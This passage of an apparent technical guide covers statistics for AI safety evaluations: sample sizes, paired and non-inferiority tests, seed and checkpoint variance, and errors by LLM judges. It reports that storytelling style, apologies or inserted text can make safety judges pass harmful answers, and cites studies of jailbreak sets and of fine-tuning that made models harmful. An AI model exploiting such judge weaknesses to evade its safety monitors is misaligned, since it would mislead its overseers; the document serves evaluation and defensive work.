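Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference with 80% power requires 969 questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the item-by-item differences, which is about what pass/fail items give when two models get different results on 11% of them. That variance comes from the example discussed earlier, but the assumptions stated there imply 1/12, which would require about 727 questions. Miller's advice that new evaluations should have at least 1,000 questions is reasonable with either figure.

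Miller states that the sample-size formula assumes a paired analysis, and it subtracts the covariance between the models' scores, though Kotawala describes it as unpaired. Kotawala's finding is still useful for comparing the two designs. Across 40 pairs of models, the unpaired design needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired design, compared with 1.7 times for A and B.

Kotawala also proposes a *resolution ratio*, the number of items in a set divided by the number needed to detect the observed difference with 80% power. A difference counts as resolved if the ratio is at least 1. For A and B the ratio is 300/400, or 0.75, so their difference is unresolved despite the p-value of 0.024.

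Applied to public leaderboards, the ratio shows how little some rankings rest on. Kotawala compared five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, and 11 of the 40 pairs were unresolved:

| Observed difference | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| up to 2 points | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| more than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 neighbouring pairs in the top ten were unresolved. The sixth and seventh models differed by 10 questions, and reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2.7 million questions. The fifth and sixth models were 1.9 points apart, a difference that would take 5,787 questions to detect. The seventh and eighth were only 0.9 points apart but would need fewer questions, 4,628, because their share of discordant items was about a fifth as large.

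For a single pair, the ratio is only the p-value on another scale, as Kotawala acknowledges. It reaches 1 when the difference is 2.80 standard errors from zero, or a p-value of about 0.005. Two models whose difference is "unresolved" may therefore still differ in quality. Calculating power from the observed difference can't show whether a result is true either, since a result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gets about 50% power. Both Kotawala and Card and colleagues warn against using power that way. When planning an evaluation, a lab should use the smallest difference that would change its decision.

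### A factor-of-two mistake

Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons. Multiplying the calculator's answer by one minus the correlation between the models' scores gives the number of items for a paired comparison only if the formula includes both models' variances, because the variance of a difference depends on both. Some formulas include only one, and the result is then half the required number of items.

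In Kotawala's example, two models have accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3, and a paired comparison needs 1,028 items. A formula that counts only one model's variance gives 736, which the shortcut reduces to 515. A formula that counts both variances gives 1,471, which the shortcut reduces to 1,030, close to the correct number. Users can check which formula a calculator uses by entering these two accuracies.

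For A and B, the mistake would give about 197 requests instead of 400, and a test on 197 would have about 50% power. The lab would think its 300 requests were more than enough.

### Why weak tests exaggerate

When a test has low power, its significant results tend to overstate the true difference. On 300 requests with 13% discordant, an observed difference must exceed about 4 points to be significant. If B's true advantage is 3 points, every significant result in B's favour therefore overstates it.

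The table shows the size of this effect for 300 requests with 13% discordant, using the normal approximation.

| True advantage of B | Power | Average significant estimate in B's favour | Significant results that favour A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8% | 5.0 points | about 10% |
| 2 points | 16% | 5.2 points | about 1% |
| 3 points | 30% | 5.4 points | under 1% |
| 5 points | 68% | 6.1 points | under 1% |
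| 8 points | 98% | 8.1 points | under 1% |

A significant estimate would typically be about 5 points whether the true advantage were 1 point or 3, so the lab can't tell these cases apart from the p-value alone.

Card and colleagues applied this argument to language-model research in 2020, using two terms from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin. A *Type-M error* exaggerates the size of a difference, and a *Type-S error* gets its sign wrong. Card and colleagues estimated the minimum detectable difference for tasks in GLUE, then a standard collection of language tests. For the smallest task, which had 147 test items, the minimum was an improvement of about 5.3 points over the best model. Papers claiming progress on that task reported an average improvement of 1.7 points.

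In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a checkpoint of a search agent scored 66.7% on one dataset and 41.7% on another, with about 36 questions per dataset. On 500 questions each, the scores fell to 55.6% and 35.0%. This is one developer's experience, and Verma had picked the checkpoint for its high scores. That selection would inflate the scores even without a significance test.

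### When a test finds nothing

*JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how instruction wording affects LLM judges, shows how a null result can mislead. An earlier version used three judges from one vendor and reported that wording had no effect on factuality ratings, but that conclusion did not hold with 24 judges.

The most common null result in safety testing is a set with no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent items is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound:

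$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation is called the rule of three, which Kaur traces to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 300 items, it gives the bound of about 1% cited earlier, and the exact formula gives 0.57% for AdvBench's 520 items. A lab would need about 3,000 items without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%.

Seeing no failures in 300 items is useful evidence against common failures but almost none against rare ones. This result is about 4.5 times as likely at a true failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.2 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would pass all 300 items about 74% of the time.

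Comparing two models that rarely fail is harder than bounding one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that an unpaired, one-sided test for a fall in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% has 18.7% power with HarmBench's 400 items and 22.6% with AdvBench's 520. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,700 items per model. Pairing the results item by item helps if the better model fails only where the other one does, but by a rough calculation, 80% power would still take about 1,300 items.

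### Showing that a change does no harm

Labs often need to show that a change did *not* make something worse. Suppose the lab also gives A and B 250 harmless requests to check whether the new training makes the model refuse too much. A refuses 10 and B refuses 15. Both models refuse 6 of the requests, only A refuses another 4, and only B refuses another 9.

The observed increase in refusals after the new training is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.27, but it would be careless to report that the training didn't increase refusals. If the lab considers a 3-point increase unacceptable, these results don't rule one out.

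In a *non-inferiority test*, the lab sets a margin in advance, which is the largest worsening it would accept. At the usual 5% level, B passes if the upper end of the 90% interval is below the margin. The interval here runs from −0.4 to 4.4 points, so B fails if the margin is 3 points. B may still be acceptable, but 250 requests were too few to determine whether it is.

An *equivalence test* excludes differences larger than the margin in either direction. The standard method, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between minus and plus the margin. Non-inferiority is usually enough for safety work, since it is an improvement if a new model refuses fewer harmless requests.

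The number of items needed depends on the gap between the true difference and the margin. With 5.2% of items discordant, as in this case, and a margin of 3 points, a non-inferiority test has 80% power with:

| True increase in refusals | Harmless requests needed |
|---|---|
| none | about 360 |
| 1 point | about 800 |
| 2 points | about 3,200 |

If the true difference is zero, an equivalence test with the same margin needs about 500 requests, because the interval must lie within both limits. Singh's planning tables use the non-inferiority calculation for equivalence claims, so their item counts are too low by a little over a quarter. At the median share of discordant items and a margin of 2 points, the tables list 1,855 items, but equivalence requires about 2,570.

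Few published comparisons come near such numbers. In Singh's collection, 1,207 of the 1,707 comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found none with an equivalence margin stated in advance.

A lab needs to fix the equivalence margin before it sees the results, because widening the margin can make almost any result pass. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 points for comparisons on 635 items. One pair of models passed, but another would have passed only at 7 points, and the paper reported near-parity for that pair instead of equivalence. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models' internal activations, a reviewer suggested a 7-point margin after the main results were known. The results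 fell inside it, but the paper labelled the analysis exploratory.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin its data support. For the refusal test, that margin would be 4.4 points, and readers could judge whether an increase of that size matters.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, with 900 paired items per model. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but all the differences were below 5 points and passed an equivalence test with a 10-point margin. That margin matched the tolerance the benchmark used for its difficulty levels, but a 10-point rise in compliance with harmful requests would be hard to call negligible.

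Margins also add up over time. If a lab replaces its model ten times, and each new model passes a non-inferiority test against the last with a 1-point margin, refusals of harmless requests could rise by almost 10 points in total. The lab could detect this rise by also testing each new model against a fixed early version.

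## Variation from repeated sampling, related items and training runs

The interval of 1 to 9 points for models A and B comes from one answer per request and one training run per model. It accounts for variation from the choice of requests and from randomness in the answers, but only if the 300 requests are independent. It doesn't account for variation between training runs. If the lab repeated the new safety training with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), it would get a somewhat different Model B.

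### Randomness in the answers

A language model normally picks each word at random from the likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model always picks the likeliest word, and higher values make it pick other words more often. Each request $i$ therefore has its own failure rate $x_i$, the share of answers that would be unsafe if the model answered that request many times. A single pass/fail result has variance $x_i(1-x_i)$, which is zero for a request the model always refuses and largest for one it refuses half the time.

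Miller uses this to split the variance of a model's overall failure rate. If the tester collects $K$ answers to each of $n$ items and averages them, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \frac{E[x_i(1-x_i)]}{K}\right)$$

The first part of the variance comes from which items are in the set, and the second comes from randomness in the answers. Sampling more answers per item shrinks only the second part. In Miller's example, the items' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6 with one answer per item. Two answers per item cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

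When two models are compared, both models' answers vary randomly, so repeats help more than they do for a single model's score. For a paired comparison on 198 items, Miller calculates that collecting 10 answers per item instead of 1 lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (This assumes the variance of 1/9 questioned earlier. With 1/12, the figures are 12.9 and 6.8.) Collecting more than 10 answers per item would lower it by less than one more point. Using ten times as many items with one answer each would lower it to about 4 points, so repeats make sense mainly when new items are expensive to write.

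A lab can measure how much a model's answers vary at random by running the model twice on the same requests. Half the share of requests on which the result changes estimates the second part of the variance. If a second run changes A's result on 15 of the 300 requests and B's on 12, the estimates are 0.025 and 0.020. Together they make up about a third of the variance of the difference between A and B (0.1275). Sampling ten answers per request would then lower the minimum detectable difference from 5.8 to about 4.8 points. The gain is much smaller than in Miller's example because a safety-trained model refuses most requests every time.

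### How far one answer can mislead

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A language model acting as judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one label.

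For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. Larsen also compared one or three answers with the majority of the five at the same temperature:

| Temperature | Match with one answer | Match with three answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

The 92.5% figure combines four temperatures, whereas a deployed model usually runs at one. The majority also includes the answer being tested, which raises agreement, especially when there are only five answers. But the three-way labels make answers look less stable than a pass/fail score would. When Larsen merged partial compliance with full compliance, the average share of requests with mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 17.8%. Merging it with refusal instead lowered the share to 11.4%. Some label changes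 came from the judge, which occasionally labelled identical answers differently. These percentages may not hold for much larger models.

A 7.5% mismatch rate shifts the overall failure rate by less than 7.5 points, because lucky refusals on some requests offset unlucky failures on others. The majority label is also a doubtful standard for safety. A request that draws an unsafe answer one time in five has a safe majority label, but a user who tries it five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. Averaging the answers preserves the one-in-five rate, which majority voting discards.

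Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. In the example with evenly spread rates, doing so turns every rate into 0 or 1. The variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer before the change, and repeats can no longer reduce it. The lab would also be measuring a different behaviour from the one its users see. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that their versions of a small Llama model were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at zero. Larsen's models complied least often at temperature 1.0, so a lab can't predict the direction of the error.

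Results vary more when a second model plays the user, because the conversation changes from run to run. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran such a test ten times per configuration, with eight Norwegian scenarios and a safety score from 0 to 100. For safety-trained models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and an average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points. They conclude that ten runs are enough to estimate the score to within about one point.

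That conclusion is too optimistic because the ten-run average includes the same nine runs. Leaving out one run moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from the ten-run average, so leaving out a run 8.3 points away moves it by 0.9 points. If the runs are independent, the ten-run average typically lies nearly 3 points from the score that unlimited runs would give.

### Why repeated answers are not new items

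With ten answers to each of 300 requests, the lab has 3,000 scored answers per model, but using $n = 3{,}000$ in the formula for the standard error can understate the uncertainty. If a model always gave the same answer to a given request, the nine repeat runs would add no information, yet the formula would make the standard error about three times smaller than with $n = 300$.

Miller objects that several answers to one question are not independent draws. They share the question's difficulty, so they add information about how the model handles that question but not about other questions. With the run-to-run changes assumed above for A and B, treating the 3,000 answers as separate items gives a standard error of 0.65 points for the difference, while the correct figure is about 1.7.

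The lab averages the ten answers to each request and then calculates the standard error across the 300 averages. Since these averages are graded scores, the lab uses a paired t-test or a permutation test instead of McNemar's test.

Sampling each request repeatedly helps much more when the claim is just about these 300 requests, because randomness in the answers is then the only source of error. The standard error falls from about 1.2 points with one answer per request to about 0.4 with ten.

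### Related items

Items can be related too. Test writers often phrase a request for one harmful behaviour, such as writing a phishing email, in several ways. If the new training taught B to recognize phishing, B will probably improve on most of those phrasings together, so improvement on ten of them is closer to one independent success than to ten.

The clustered standard error allows for this. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the difference between A's and B's scores on item $i$ in group $c$, and let $\bar d$ be the average difference. Miller's formula for paired comparisons is equivalent to

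$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

For each group, the lab adds up the items' deviations from the average and squares the total. If the deviations within a group are unrelated, they tend to cancel, and the resulting standard error is close to the ordinary one. If they mostly share a sign, the totals are large and the standard error grows.

Miller measured the effect on three capability tests with Anthropic models. DROP and RACE-H contain several questions about each text, and MGSM contains each maths problem in ten languages. The last column, calculated from the ratios, shows how many independent questions would give the same precision.

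| Test | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

When all groups have the same size $m$, clustering multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the differences for two items in the same group.

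Suppose the lab's 300 requests are 30 harmful behaviours in 10 phrasings each, and the within-group correlation in the paired differences is 0.3. The multiplier is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 300 requests provide about as much information as 81 independent ones. The standard error of the difference rises from 2.1 to 4.0 points. The 95% interval, previously 1.0 to 9.0 points, widens to between −2.8 and 12.8 points and now includes zero. The minimum detectable difference rises from 5.8 to about 11 points.

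The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is close to the value for MGSM, whose groups also have ten members and whose ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28. The MGSM value describes one model's scores. The correlation in the differences between two models may well be lower, because pairing removes the difficulty that both models share. The lab should estimate the correlation in these differences from its own results. In this example, even a correlation of 0.06 would widen the interval enough to reach zero.

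McNemar's test also treats the 39 discordant requests as independent, so its p-value of 0.024 is too low if they cluster by behaviour. A permutation test can account for this clustering by swapping the model labels for all ten phrasings of a behaviour together.

Writing more phrasings does little to solve the problem. With a correlation of 0.3, 30 behaviours can never provide more information than 100 independent requests, however many phrasings the lab writes. If it spread the same 300 requests over 150 behaviours with two phrasings each, they would be worth about 231, and the interval would run from 0.4 to 9.6 points. (The earlier interval is also slightly too narrow, because 30 groups are few for estimating a standard error. The usual small-sample correction widens it to −3.1 to 13.1.)

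The items in some sets can be grouped in more than one way. HarmBench includes a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One version of this collection combines 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates to make 1,212 prompts. Two prompts can share a request or a template, so an analysis that groups them only by request doesn't account for the similarity between prompts that share a template.

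### One checkpoint or a training method

The analysis so far compares two particular models. That is the right comparison if the lab only has to decide whether to release B in place of A, since it doesn't matter then whether B is safer because of a good method or a lucky run. But if the lab plans to train its next model the same way, it is relying on the claim that the new training method produces safer models. One run of each method gives a sample of only one per method for testing that claim.

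The lab's 40 variants come from only 8 training runs, one per configuration, so differences between configurations mix the effect of the settings with random variation between runs. The five checkpoints from each run share a training history, so they don't count as independent runs. To support the wider claim, the lab has to train several models with each method, changing only the seed.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment on safety-trained models. They ran pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, three times on each of 25 data recipes. They then gave each of the 75 resulting models the same safety training with two different seeds, which produced 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

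The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in models' failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%. These percentages are rough, and the 95% interval for the seed's share runs from 11% to 37%. Estimating a recipe's average failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. With three pretraining runs per recipe, the standard error fell to 1.99 points. When two recipes were compared using one model each, their order was the opposite of that in the six-model averages in 23.4% of cases.

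A lab that compares two kinds of safety training usually starts both from the same pretrained model, which removes the 32%. By a rough calculation from Chang and colleagues' figures, changing only the safety-training seed typically moved the failure rate by about 2 percentage points. Their models were small and failed far more often than A or B, so this figure is at best a guide to the size of the problem.

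If the lab's runs also vary by 2 points, the interval for the difference between the two *methods* depends on how many models the lab trains with each. The table assumes that the observed difference stays at 5 points and the requests are independent.

| Training runs per method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | −1.9 to 11.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | −0.2 to 10.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.3 to 9.7 |
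| 10 | 2.2 | 0.6 to 9.4 |

After about five runs, most of the remaining error comes from the 300 requests, and more training runs reduce it very little. The table treats the 2-point spread between runs as known. A lab that has to estimate the spread from three runs per method would get a considerably wider interval.

### Other measurements of seeds and checkpoints

Studies of larger models suggest that a spread of about 2 points is plausible, though some spreads are larger and some smaller. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on a method for controlling refusals, compared two seeds for several versions of its safety training. The largest gaps between seeds were 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers and 8.0 points in refusals of harmless requests. The seed could therefore determine whether a model passes the test for excessive refusals that the lab runs alongside its safety test.

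Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, which tends to weaken earlier safety training, and repeated each run with five seeds. Two runs of one recipe, differing only in seed, produced models that fulfilled 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests. They chose this gap because it was the widest of many, and it includes randomness in the answers, so the typical effect of a seed is smaller.

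Large effects remain clear despite variation between seeds. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model against a second model that attacks it, used three seeds for one of its base models. Its main safety gains over an earlier method were ten to a hundred times the spread between seeds. The two methods' rates of compliance with harmless requests differed by 0.03 points, while the standard deviations across seeds were 0.49 and 0.23, so the paper rightly treats that difference as noise.

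Results from two seeds can also appear to disagree more than they do. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure code and tested whether they became harmful on unrelated subjects. The effect was significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed in three others. A significant result with one seed and a non-significant result with the other don't establish a difference between the seeds. In one of those three models, Llama-3.1-70B, harmful answers increased with both seeds, by 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale. These results are best read as showing that the size of the effect is uncertain.

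Failure rates also change during a single run. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports rates of 18.3%, 21.4%, 19.7%, 17.6% and 16.3% at five successive checkpoints of an exploratory run. The highest and lowest are 5.1 points apart, about the same as the gap between A and B. Part of that difference may be real progress in training, but if a lab picks the best of several checkpoints, that checkpoint's low failure rate will be partly due to noise.

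Labs already save checkpoints during training, and the variation between them can give a first idea of how much seeds matter. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of capability benchmarks, found that benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between seeds. The squared correlations ($R^2$) were 0.82 for seeds that changed the model's starting values and 0.86 for seeds that changed the order of the data. A strong correlation doesn't make the two spreads equal in size, so a lab would still need a few repeated runs to estimate the seed spread from the checkpoint spread. *SafeBranch* (2026), which trains agents to act safely in simulated environments, used one seed throughout and warns readers not to treat its variation between checkpoints as variation between seeds.

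The word "seed" can also cause confusion, because it can refer to sampling answers or to training. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, sampled answers five times from one fixed trained model and states that this is no substitute for retraining. Training seeds can also have no effect, so identical scores across training runs are a reason to check the code. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), the program never passed the seed to the part that orders the training examples, and one method scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

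Many studies lack the resources for repeated training, but they can be honest about what their intervals omit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained each of its configurations once and states that its intervals leave out variation between seeds, so they apply only to those particular models. The omitted variation may be large. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retrained one recipe with new seeds and found that the variance between runs was about twice the sampling variance that error bars usually show, although this was not on a safety test.

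### Estimating the sources together

A hierarchical model, also called a multilevel or mixed model, estimates all these sources at once from the individual scored answers. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of failure divided by the chance of a safe answer. For a lab with several training runs per method, one reasonable version is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_{\text{method}} + u_{\text{run}} + v_{\text{behaviour}} + w_{\text{behaviour, method}} + z_{\text{request}}$$

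Here $\beta$ is the average level for each method. The other terms are deviations around it, and the model assumes that each kind follows a bell curve centred on zero with its own spread. The estimated spreads show how much each source contributes. The lab should include $w$, which lets the new training help more with some behaviours than with others. Without it, the model assumes that B's advantage in log-odds is the same for every behaviour, and the interval for the difference becomes too narrow, which is the problem the clustered standard error is meant to prevent.

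The estimate for each group also draws on data from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling. Suppose B fails on 3 of the 10 phrasings of one behaviour and on 10% of all requests. If the within-group correlation in B's own scores is 0.3, the pooled estimate for that behaviour is about 26%, slightly below the observed 30%. With only two phrasings, the estimate would move more than halfway from the observed rate to the overall 10%.

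Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to results from 22 language models on three capability benchmarks. The method gave narrower intervals than simple averaging for performance on similar items, but required more assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. According to NIST's summary, the tested models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems. They answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more between table questions. An evaluator with money for more runs should therefore add new table questions, and is more likely to benefit from collecting repeated answers on the logic problems.

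Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a Bayesian multilevel model and software for fitting it in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The levels are repeated answers, items, subdomains, domains and language models, and a lab can add training runs as another level. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the approach especially for expensive agent tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

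In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model estimated its success rate at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the items would be about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domain rates. Which estimate is better depends on how much each domain matters to the evaluator, which can't be determined statistically.

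Luettgau and colleagues treat two language models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe here because a model tested on very few items has an interval so wide that it would contain almost any other, and a lack of data would then count as evidence of equal safety. Fixing a margin in advance, as in the equivalence tests described earlier, avoids this problem.

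Repeated training runs are still necessary with a hierarchical model. Two runs per method give little information about the spread between runs, so a Bayesian estimate of it depends mostly on the prior. A lab that has kept results from earlier repeated runs can base the prior on those. Otherwise it should repeat the analysis with several plausible values for the spread and check whether B's method still appears better.

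## Errors made by automated graders

Every calculation so far has treated the pass/fail scores as correct. Most labs get these scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, and judges make mistakes. Mistakes that affect two models equally make a real difference between them harder to detect, but a judge that errs more often on one model's answers can give equally safe models different scores.

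### A difference that more items will not remove

Suppose that models A and B both have a true failure rate of 15%, but B's answers sound more cautious, with warnings and disclaimers even when they give the harmful content. The judge never marks a safe answer as a failure, but it catches 90% of A's failures and only 60% of B's. The measured failure rates are then 13.5% for A and 9% for B, so B looks safer by 4.5 percentage points.

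Adding requests makes this worse. If the judge's verdicts differ between the models on 13% of requests, as in the lab's results, a paired test will find a significant difference this often:

| Requests | True difference | Expected measured difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4.5 points | 24% |
| 300 | 0 | 4.5 points | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 4.5 points | 98% |

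The confidence interval allows only for sampling error, so with more requests it narrows around 4.5 points, the wrong answer.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If $p$ is the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of safe answers it wrongly marks as failures, then

$$\text{measured rate} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

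When the judge's detection rate $s$ and false-alarm rate $f$ are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$. A judge that catches 75% of both models' failures, with no false alarms, would shrink a true 5-point difference to 3.75 points, but it wouldn't create a difference where none exists. If only the judge's overall accuracy is the same for both models, it can create a false difference. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true failure rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected measured rates are 46% and 60%.

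The lab's result could arise this way. If both models actually failed on 45 of the 300 requests, and the judge caught all of A's failures but only 30 of B's, the lab would have found the same totals. The judge would still have graded 95% of B's answers correctly.

Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a real case of unequal errors. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive way of answering safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake on other models.

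### How answer style sways safety judges

The 60% catch rate was an assumption, but experiments on safety judges have found effects of a similar size. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) had a language model rewrite answers in different styles. With a storytelling style, the share of harmful answers missed rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points for three judges, while human judgments hardly changed. Bullet points slightly improved the judges' accuracy.

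A judge that catches a larger share of one model's failures than another's creates a false difference between the models. If both models have the same true failure rate and there are no false alarms, the false difference is that rate multiplied by the gap between the two catch rates. At a true failure rate of 15%, a gap of 24 points creates a false difference of 3.6 points, and a gap of 12 points creates 1.8. When both models rarely fail, missed failures matter less and false alarms matter more, because nearly all the answers are safe. A judge that wrongly flags an extra 2% of one model's safe answers will then add almost 2 points to that model's measured failure rate.

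Judges differ greatly in how much an answer's style affects their verdicts. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added short fixed texts to 600 otherwise unchanged answers and compared the verdicts of eight judges. Most judges' verdicts barely changed. The text with the largest effect made one LLM judge change about 20% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", while another changed only 0.4%. A stricter grading prompt that told the first judge to ignore tone and framing reduced its rate from 20% to 1.7%. Texts that altered only the tone and made no new claim had much smaller effects, about 2% on the two most affected LLM judges and at most 0.6% on the rest.

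Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, the 20% fell only to 18%, because the judge made the same mistake each time.

Combining different judges helps more, but only partly. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 judges which of two answers was safer. When the answers were identical except for an added apology, most judges preferred the apologetic one, in the worst case almost every time. In a more realistic test with answers from two models, adding apologies to one model's answers moved its win rate by up to 15 points. Panels of judges were more robust and agreed better with people, but apologies swayed even the best panel. The judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the most robust.

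A judge's reliability also depends on the subject and on the judge's size. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at recognizing overt harm such as violence. In the Norwegian tests by Gautam and colleagues, a judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% of severe failures as minor or as passes, compared with about 10% for judges with 35 and 122 billion. A stronger AI judge, not people, provided the reference ratings, so these figures leave out any mistakes it shares with the tested judges.

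### Why high agreement is weak protection

Labs usually check a judge by having people grade a sample of answers and measuring how often the judge agrees with them. Raw agreement can be high just because most answers are safe. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader reports a failure. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above 0.6 count as "substantial" and values above 0.8 as "almost perfect".

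In the example where both models truly fail on 15% of requests, the judge labels 96% of all answers correctly, and kappa is 0.84. A lab that pooled the two models' answers would call this agreement almost perfect and then report a difference between the models that doesn't exist. Calculated separately, kappa is 0.94 for model A and 0.72 for model B. Both values look acceptable, so the lab would have to compare them to notice the problem.

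Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge agreeing with the truth on a share $r$ of a model's answers can misstate that model's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. The measured difference between two models can therefore be off by as much as $2(1-r)$. Even 97.5% agreement on each model allows a false difference of 5 points, as large as the lab's whole result. This is a worst case, in which all the errors on each model go the same way, but a judge that mistakes caution for safety makes errors of this kind.

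Arawjo simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error and ran standard tests on their raw scores. The tests found far too many differences where none existed. For pass/fail scores, a higher kappa lowered the risk but did not remove it. In one setting with a kappa of 0.81, about 37% of comparisons gave a false positive.

On rating scales such as 1 to 5, the risk of false positives was greatest when agreement was high for several common measures. For quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more, the false positive rate peaked at agreement of about 0.8 to 0.9 and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99.

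A likely reason is that bias is easy to detect when a judge's scores are precise. Suppose a judge rates all of B's answers half a point too safe but otherwise matches people closely. Agreement will be high, and a test will pick up the steady half-point difference. If the judge's scores also contain a lot of random error, agreement falls and the bias becomes harder to detect. The false-positive rates depend on the biases that Arawjo built into the simulations, so they don't estimate how often real evaluations go wrong.

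Arawjo also gives an example with real judges, taken from education rather than safety. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six LLM judges and, as a careful researcher would, validated the average against human scores for 30 random essays per topic. Weighted kappa was 0.66, or "substantial" agreement. Yet the raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and in three of the six pairwise comparisons. These differences came entirely from small biases, such as rating one topic 0.15 points too high on the five-point scale.

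After a correction for judge bias, the p-value was 0.31. Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 random samples of essays for human scoring, and the test was significant in 5% of them, the rate expected when there is no difference. Arawjo chose these topics because the raters' scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a validated judge can produce a false finding, but not how often this happens.

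### Prediction-powered inference

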